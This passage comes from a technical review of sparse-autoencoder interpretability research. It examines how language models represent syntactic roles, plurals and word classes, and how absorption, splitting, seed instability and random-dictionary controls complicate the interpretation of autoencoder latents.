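Syntactic roles raise a further problem, because a role means little unless the model also represents which word has it. "The dog sees the cat" and "the cat sees the dog" contain the same words and the same roles. If one vector has to summarise the whole sentence, there are two simple ways to build a dictionary for it:

| Dictionary | Active on "the dog sees the cat" | Active on "the cat sees the dog" |
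|---|---|---|
| separate word and role latents | dog, cat, subject, object | dog, cat, subject, object |
| one latent per pair | dog as subject, cat as object | cat as subject, dog as object |

Leaving out the verb, separate latents give the same list for both sentences, so they don't record who sees whom. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) explains more generally that adding vectors represents an unordered set, and that a relation needs an extra mechanism to bind its parts.

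Giving each noun-role pair its own latent solves the problem but requires many latents. With 10,000 nouns and ten roles, there are 100,000 pairs, which would take up most of the dictionary that Bondielli and colleagues used. Encoding nouns and roles separately would need only 10,010 latents.

A tensor product representation avoids choosing between them. It gives each word, or filler, a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*, and adds up their products:

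$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i .$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. Let "dog" be (1, 0), "cat" (0, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). Then "dog as subject" is (1, 1, 0, 0) and "cat as object" is (0, 0, 1, −1), so "the dog sees the cat" is their sum, (1, 1, 1, −1). "The cat sees the dog" has a different vector, (1, −1, 1, 1). Averaging the first two coordinates and then the last two gives the subject, which is (1, 0), or "dog", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "cat", for the second.

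An autoencoder trained on such vectors could learn one latent for each of the four pairs. Only two latents would then be active per sentence, which training for sparsity favours. The subject role would be distributed over the latents "dog as subject" and "cat as subject". It would still have its own direction in the model, because half the sum of the four coordinates is 1 for either word as subject and 0 for either word as object, so a linear probe could detect it.

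### Autoencoders derived from fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real models have this structure. Their sentences all follow the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with one of five verbs and with subjects and objects drawn from 77 occupations. For language models, they used the activation at the full stop, which has to summarise the whole sentence. A small network built from filler and role vectors explained over 60% of the variance in these activations, and over 90% in models designed to produce sentence embeddings.

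They then trained autoencoders on these activations and compared the latents with a list of known concepts, each a pair of a position and a word, such as "actor as subject". Some autoencoders had ordinary TopK training, and others had the same training plus supervision, an extra loss that tied each latent to one concept. Zhang and McCoy also built a third kind without training, by calculating its weights from the filler and role vectors.

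R² measures reconstruction as the share of variance explained. Quality is the probability that a concept's latent is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so chance level is 50%.

| Model | TopK: R² / quality | Supervised: R² / quality | Calculated: R² / quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 / 94.1% | 0.998 / 99.8% | 0.993 / 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.984 / 94.0% | 0.989 / 99.9% | 0.982 / 99.3% |
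| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 / 97.9% | 0.991 / 99.5% | 0.985 / 99.9% |

The calculated autoencoders do almost as well as the supervised ones, and sometimes better. A dictionary with one latent per word-role pair can therefore describe activations that are built from separate words and roles. Finding a latent for "actor as subject" doesn't show that the model stores that pair as a unit.

The TopK scores are harder to interpret. If subjects and objects are drawn independently, a latent that responds to "actor" in either role would be active on only about one in 77 of the sentences where "actor" isn't the subject. Its quality score for "actor as subject" would be about 99%, higher than any of the TopK scores, so we can't tell from the TopK scores whether ordinary training produces latents for words in roles or just latents for words. We also can't use the study to find a latent for "subject" alone,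 because every sentence has a subject.

Zhang and McCoy also used the word and role vectors to replace one subject with another inside the models, and the effect on the output was almost identical to that of ordinary patching (correlations above 0.999). This supports the idea that the models use the information. But exchanging a whole vector for "actor as subject" with one for "linguist as subject" would have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the models encode words and roles separately. To test that directly, they ran an exploratory experiment in which they left some word-role pairs out of training. The network built from word and role vectors still approximated the activations for those pairs, which it could not do if each pair had an unrelated vector.

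Real sentences are much less regular, and Zhang and McCoy leave nested structures such as syntax trees to future work. Houghton and colleagues found that, in natural text, the part of a noun's activation shared by all subjects was about as large as the part specific to one noun in one role, which suggests a mixture.

### Latents for names as indirect objects

In a standard interpretability test, GPT-2 small, an early language model, should complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, first built a dictionary by hand for the components that perform this task, with one vector for each name as indirect object, one for each name as subject, and one for each order of the names. In over 80% of cases,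 swapping one vector for another changed the model's prediction in the same way as actually changing the prompt.

Their sparse autoencoders did worse. With autoencoders trained only on these prompts, the team could change the order by editing two to six latents, but had little success changing the indirect object. With autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, the team often had to edit 32 or more latents to have a measurable effect. Information that a single vector can carry in the model may therefore be spread over dozens of latents in a general-purpose autoencoder.

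A role can also be missing from the dictionary. One attention head uses the names of both the subject and the indirect object, and removing either affects the prediction about equally. But the autoencoders learned latents for many indirect objects and few subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, the autoencoders learned more latents for subjects.

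Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small autoencoder on the same task and found at least one latent for each of 16 names as indirect object, with average strengths of 30 to 52 when the name was the indirect object and 7 or less when it was the subject. These latents seem to encode a name in a particular grammatical role. But Munigety measured them at the last word of the prompt, where the indirect object is also the next word, so we can't tell whether a latent encodes "Mary is the indirect object" or "the next word is Mary".

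Ablating 15 of these latents together left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which Munigety takes as evidence of redundant pathways. However, each prompt has only one indirect object, so for most prompts the test removes little more than one relevant latent. Across ten latents, selectivity correlated negatively (−0.56) with the effect of ablation. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active for indirect objects as for subjects, while the latent for "Jane" was only 19 times as active, yet ablating the "Sid" latent had less than a third of the effect. Ten latents are too few to establish a rule, but a search that picks the most selective latent could easily miss those whose ablation has the largest effect.

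### Subjects and objects at the noun itself

Binding a role to a word is less of a problem at the noun's own position. If a latent for subjects is active at "dog", the position already identifies the word. A latent can therefore represent a role without being specific to one word, and Hanna and Mueller found some latents of this kind in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*.

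The test items were garden-path sentences, which seem at first to have one structure and turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is probably the object of "signed", and a comma should follow. But it could be the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was safe". The difference between the probabilities of "," and "was" measures which structure the model prefers. In a second type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", the comparison is between a full stop and "was".

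The circuits for these two types of sentence in Pythia-70m contained 65 and 155 latents. Most were in the embeddings or the first two layers and responded to single words. Later layers had latents for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. To test them, Hanna and Mueller raised the activations of the subject latents and set those of the object latents to zero at the last noun, and also changed the latents for clause endings. This reversed the model's preference in the first type, and the opposite changes reversed it in the second. Changing the same number of random latents had no effect.

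This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses latents for syntactic roles that apply to many words. It supports encoding in compact groups more than in single latents, because the experimenters changed whole groups at once. They also raised latents to 2.0, although the average strength on these sentences was 0.27 to 0.41, so the experiment shares some of the weakness of steering latent 4:mlp:961 for agreement.

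The circuits are also far from complete. Their faithfulness was 3.48 and 0.20, where 1 would match the full model, and many hundreds of latents were needed to get close to 1. A few latents can therefore change how the model analyses a sentence, although many more contribute to its usual choice. On ambiguous sentences, over half the latents for each structure were active, so latents for "subject" and "object" can both be active on the same noun.

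Gemma-2-2b also has role latents, but doesn't seem to use them for every task that depends on roles. Hanna and Mueller asked it questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", where the boy is the one being fed. Gemma answered 71% to 83% of these questions correctly. The circuits for answering shared almost no latents with those for predicting the next word, and changing the role latents had little effect on the answers.

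### Roles without a word in the usual place

In "I wonder who the man liked", the object of "liked" is "who", which comes three words before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. (This "filler" is unrelated to the fillers in tensor products.) Relative clauses and clefts also have a filler and a gap, so a model could represent all three constructions in the same way or learn each separately.

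*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) traced the mechanisms for several constructions and found that they partly carry over from one to another. Evidence from training is less consistent. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which training LSTMs on extra examples of clefts and similar sentences did not help them with other filler-gap constructions. We can't infer from either result how many latents a shared representation would need.

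Filler-gap sentences, such as those containing "who the man liked", would also test the object latent in Pythia-70m. Here "who" is the object of "liked", but the model can't determine this at "who", since the sentence might continue "who liked the man". If the latent represents objects in general, it should become active at "liked". If it only represents nouns that follow a verb or preposition, it should stay inactive.

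## Whether the autoencoder itself produces the pattern

The 34 latents for nouns in Bondielli's dictionary and the eight for plural nouns in Pythia's may partly reflect the autoencoders rather than the models. Two faults of trained dictionaries, splitting and absorption, tend to raise such counts.

### One plural mark, several latents

Suppose a model adds the same vector at every plural noun, and a small dictionary has one latent for that vector. In a text with 100 plural nouns, the latent is active on all 100. Of these nouns, 45 refer to objects, 40 to people and 15 to animals. The words for people include "men" (five times), "children" (four times) and "women" (three times).

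A wider dictionary might instead have separate latents for plural objects, people and animals, which is called splitting. In one case, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Absorption can occur when a dictionary has both a general latent, such as one for plurals, and a more specific one, such as one for "men". The dictionary can represent "men" with two active latents, one for the plural and one for "man". Alternatively, the "men" latent's direction can include the plural vector, and the plural latent can stay inactive. The reconstruction is identical, but the second solution is sparser, so training favours it. The plural latent then still responds to "dogs" and "lamps" but misses "men", and its label would not show this.

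The table shows how many latents we would need for 95% coverage in each case, with the number of nouns that each latent adds:

| Dictionary | Latents and the nouns they add | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| one plural latent | plural (100) | 1 |
| with splitting | objects (45), people (40), animals (15) | 3 |
| with absorption | plural (88), "men" (5), "children" (4), "women" (3) | 3 |
| with both | objects (45), people (28), animals (15), "men" (5), "children" (4), "women" (3) | 5 |

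The model adds the same vector in all four cases, and removing it would have the same effect on the verb each time. But interventions on latents can mislead us. For example, ablating the general plural latent at "men" changes nothing, because the latent is already zero there.

Absorption causes no errors in this example because "men" is always plural. It would cause errors for "sheep", since a "sheep" latent that included the plural vector would also add it to singular uses. Absorption is therefore most likely for properties that can be determined from the word form alone. Almost every "the" is a determiner, so a latent for "the" can absorb a general determiner direction. If latents for "a", "this" and the other forms do the same, a general determiner latent becomes redundant. We would expect the 11 determiner latents in Bondielli's dictionary if Llama had no general direction for determiners,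 but also if it had one and the dictionary absorbed it.

### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for this fault with a spelling task in which Gemma-2-2B had to name the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations and compared it with the most similar latent in each of many public autoencoders. No autoencoder's latents performed as well as the probes. When an autoencoder had few active latents per token, its letter latents tended to be right when active but miss many words, whereas those in autoencoders with many active latents tended to miss fewer words but be wrong more often when active.

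One of these latents, number 6510 in a layer-3 dictionary, seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, a latent for the word "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as strong on "short" as latent 6510 is on typical S-words, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction as latent 6510 does on those words.

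Ablating latent 1085, the latent for the word "short", affected the spelling of that word far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it. The latent for the word therefore contained the information about its first letter.

They also reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four perpendicular directions and four latents. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When direction 1 occurred only together with direction 0, the latent for direction 0 did not activate if direction 1 was present, and the latent for direction 1 learned the sum of the two directions. Absorption therefore doesn't require superposition or a shortage of latents.

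Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens, and the autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption.

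A word's first letter is fixed by the word itself, like the number of "men" or the word class of "the", although it isn't a grammatical property. Bondielli's dictionary has 32 latents per coordinate, slightly more than the widest dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested for Gemma, so it probably has absorption too. Nobody has measured how much of this absorption affects word classes.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

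The nested Matryoshka design should make absorption harder, because its first block of latents has to reconstruct the activation without the later blocks. If the plural latent is in the first block and the "men" latent is in a later one, the first block can reconstruct the plural part of "men" only if the plural latent is active, and its error increases otherwise.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, includes a test for absorption. It found that Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse than others at reconstruction but better at keeping concepts apart, especially in large dictionaries.

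*Feature Hedging* describes a drawback of this design. When a dictionary has too few latents for the properties in the data, a latent tends to mix properties that often occur together. A small first block is narrow in this sense. If it has a latent for nouns but none for determiners, the noun latent may also partly encode whatever usually accompanies nouns. The latent could then look like a clean general category even though its direction is wrong.

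*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that nesting doesn't guarantee the right directions. The researchers created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Matryoshka autoencoders and two other types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while TopK autoencoders recovered 43%. All four types found mostly the most common directions, which is encouraging for grammar because most grammatical properties are common. But the artificial directions occurred independently, so the test had no equivalent of "men" always being plural.

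In practice, nesting wasn't enough for Pythia, whose eight plural latents come from a Matryoshka dictionary.

### Whether latents are basic units

If splitting were the only difference between dictionaries, a wider one would be a more detailed version of a narrower one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measuring the reconstruction error. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

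Some latents reduced the error, so the narrower dictionary had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the 768-latent dictionary resembles it. Other latents increased the error because they duplicated information the narrower dictionary already had. These could replace similar latents in the narrower dictionary, but often this did not simply split one latent into several. Some latents in the wider dictionary resembled several in the narrower one and seemed to combine them.

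Leask and colleagues attribute this to training for sparsity, since one latent for "blue square" can replace two for "blue" and "square". A property such as colour would then be distributed over several latents, as with the Italian endings and the pairs of words and roles, even if the model represents colour separately.

To take such combinations apart, the team trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four to describe each original latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people and words starting with a capital "E", among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

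This shows that many latents share parts, but not that the meta-latents are the model's real units. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and they come from another sparse autoencoder, which could have the same faults. The method could still be useful for studying grammar. If Bondielli's 34 noun latents shared a single meta-latent that verb latents lacked, that would suggest the dictionary had split one noun direction among them.

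### Different seeds

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They matched each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

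By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. In their own tests, overlap between seeds was higher with L1 training, longer training and fewer latents.

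Paulo and Belrose's examples include two grammatical latents. One responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and has a close match in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.97. The second responds to definite articles and other words common in legal language. Its counterpart has a similarity of only 0.27 and responds to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose the examples partly for their clear labels, so these two cases don't show how often grammatical latents reappear.

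Bondielli's dictionary is the same size as the one for Llama and comes from the same organisation, though it was trained on the residual stream. If 30% of its latents reappeared with another seed, about 150 of the 498 selected ones would. The true share may be higher, because the most frequently active latents in Pythia were usually shared across all nine seeds, and latents that cover a word class tend to be active often.

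A latent that does not reappear in other training runs may still reflect something in the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

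The latents in this second group had different directions in each run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. For example, in a three-dimensional region, one dictionary might have a latent along each of three perpendicular axes, and another might have a latent that points equally between them. That latent's similarity to each axis is only 0.58, so it counts as missing from the first dictionary, although the three latents there can reproduce it exactly. In such a case, the seed determines which axes the autoencoder picks within a region set by the model.

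Grammatical latents may be more stable than average. The automatic labels of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, constructions and syntactic roles, while those of unstable latents more often mentioned capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of labels for stable latents and 4.1% for unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11.3% and 38.9%, respectively. Removing stable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensated for the unstable latents' lower activity.

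For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million, but the accuracy of the best single latent for a concept hardly depended on the amount of data. The finding that some latent predicts a category may therefore survive retraining, even if retraining changes which latent it is.

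### Latents that are active together

Because training penalises or limits activity, Sun and colleagues tested whether frequently active latents, known as dense latents, might also be a fault of the autoencoder. They removed the directions of dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned few dense latents, so the activations themselves seem to vary along these directions on most tokens. The dense latents for "meaningful words" in early layers may therefore reflect a real distinction in the model between content words and function words.

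They also found that dense latents tend to form pairs with opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to describe both ends of one axis. Counting latents would then count a single direction in the model twice.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied groups of latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b that are active on the same tokens. One such group in Gemma is active on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". One latent is active in every case, and others indicate the quantity, partly by their relative strengths. The "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent in "many of", and weaker in "almost all of". The encoding of quantity is distributed in this dictionary, because no single latent distinguishes all these phrases.

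The dictionary used here has about 80 active latents per token. In a sparser dictionary for the same model and layer, with about 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar group whose members seemed to correspond to more distinct categories. The difference must therefore come from the autoencoder. In GPT-2, such groups also became smaller and rarer as dictionaries became wider. The analysis of the word "of" relies on manual inspection of a few groups, but it is the clearest example here of a change in the dictionary alone making an encoding look more localised.

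Sometimes a property needs several latents because it has more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week lie on a circle in a model's activation space. A circle needs two coordinates, and neither is useful alone because different days can share a value on one of them. An autoencoder can only place latents at points around the circle, and how many it places depends on its dictionary.

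None of the grammar studies described so far shows that a grammatical category has this structure. The single direction for number in Yao's attention head is evidence against it, as are the perpendicular directions that Klerings's group found for tense and aspect. The quantities in Gemma's "of" group form a continuum from "some" to "all", but they concern meaning more than grammar. Case, which has four values in German and six in Russian, would be a better place to look for this structure than number.

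### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders found the model's own units, we might expect their latents to make good classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on latents with probes on raw activations in 113 classification tasks, including under conditions that should favour latents, such as very little training data or wrong labels. The latents helped in some tasks, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

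*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for steering two Gemma models and for detecting concepts in them. Prompting worked best for steering, and simple methods such as subtracting the average activations of two groups worked best for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

One reply is that an autoencoder is meant to decompose information, not to outperform a probe. A probe needs labelled examples of a category someone has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder can suggest categories without labels. The autoencoder also discards some of the activation, so we should expect some loss of accuracy. This is a good defence of using latents for exploration. Bondielli's latents score lower than raw activations, but for the same reasons this doesn't by itself count against their description of word classes.

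The defence is much weaker when someone claims that a particular latent represents a category. If a latent for "starts with S" misses "short", the decomposition has failed, since the linear probe shows that a single direction separates words that start with S from other words. Autoencoders do poorly on all three of the relevant tests of decomposition, which are absorption, reproducibility and the recovery of known directions.

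### Random dictionaries and untrained models

Good scores can also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. One version fixed the decoder directions. Another fixed the encoder directions, so chance largely determined which tokens a latent responded to. A third let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

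| Test | Fully trained | Restricted decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| accuracy of the best single latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows use different autoencoder types and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The causal editing test swaps latents to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The restricted decoder scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90.

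The restricted decoder can still learn a great deal, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting vectors. A turn that large can give a direction a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting vector, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The completely random decoder is a stricter test, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

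The success of single latents in a dictionary with random parts matters more for grammar. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They tested concepts such as professions, languages and news topics, but not parts of speech. Still, any search for the best noun or passive latent should be repeated in a dictionary with random parts. Jing and colleagues compared interventions on their selected latents with interventions on randomly chosen ones, but a randomly chosen latent is a weaker control than the best of many thousands in such a dictionary.

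Untrained models provide a different control, because the autoencoder can learn normally but the model has learned nothing about language. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's study, explained variance was almost the same for the trained Pythia-70m and an untrained copy. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also have latents with plausible labels.

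An untrained transformer still gives each token its own random starting vector and carries it forward through the layers. An autoencoder could therefore learn latents for "the", "a" and "of", and we might mistake them for evidence of grammar. Bondielli's count for determiners could be about the same in an untrained Llama, but the count for nouns should differ, because without training "dog" has no more in common with "table" than with "of". About 34 latents could cover most nouns in the untrained model only if they were also active on many other words.

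Word identity alone can't explain some findings. The latent that responds to both Finnish and Indonesian plurals depends on something the model learned, because these words share nothing that a random network would preserve. Changing a latent can make a model write "is" instead of "are", and this effect depends on training too, because an untrained model has no preference for the right verb.

Latents also differ between models in ways that follow from how each model works. Liu and Deng compared latents' directions with the vectors that models use to read and predict tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for both, and latents tied to a coherent set of tokens are common in its first and last layers and rarer in between. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors. Its latents that recognise particular input tokens are common in early layers but soon become rare, while those that promote particular output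 tokens increase steadily and make up over half of the latents in the last layer. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the latents Bondielli's group found at layer 30 of a closely related model concern the next word.
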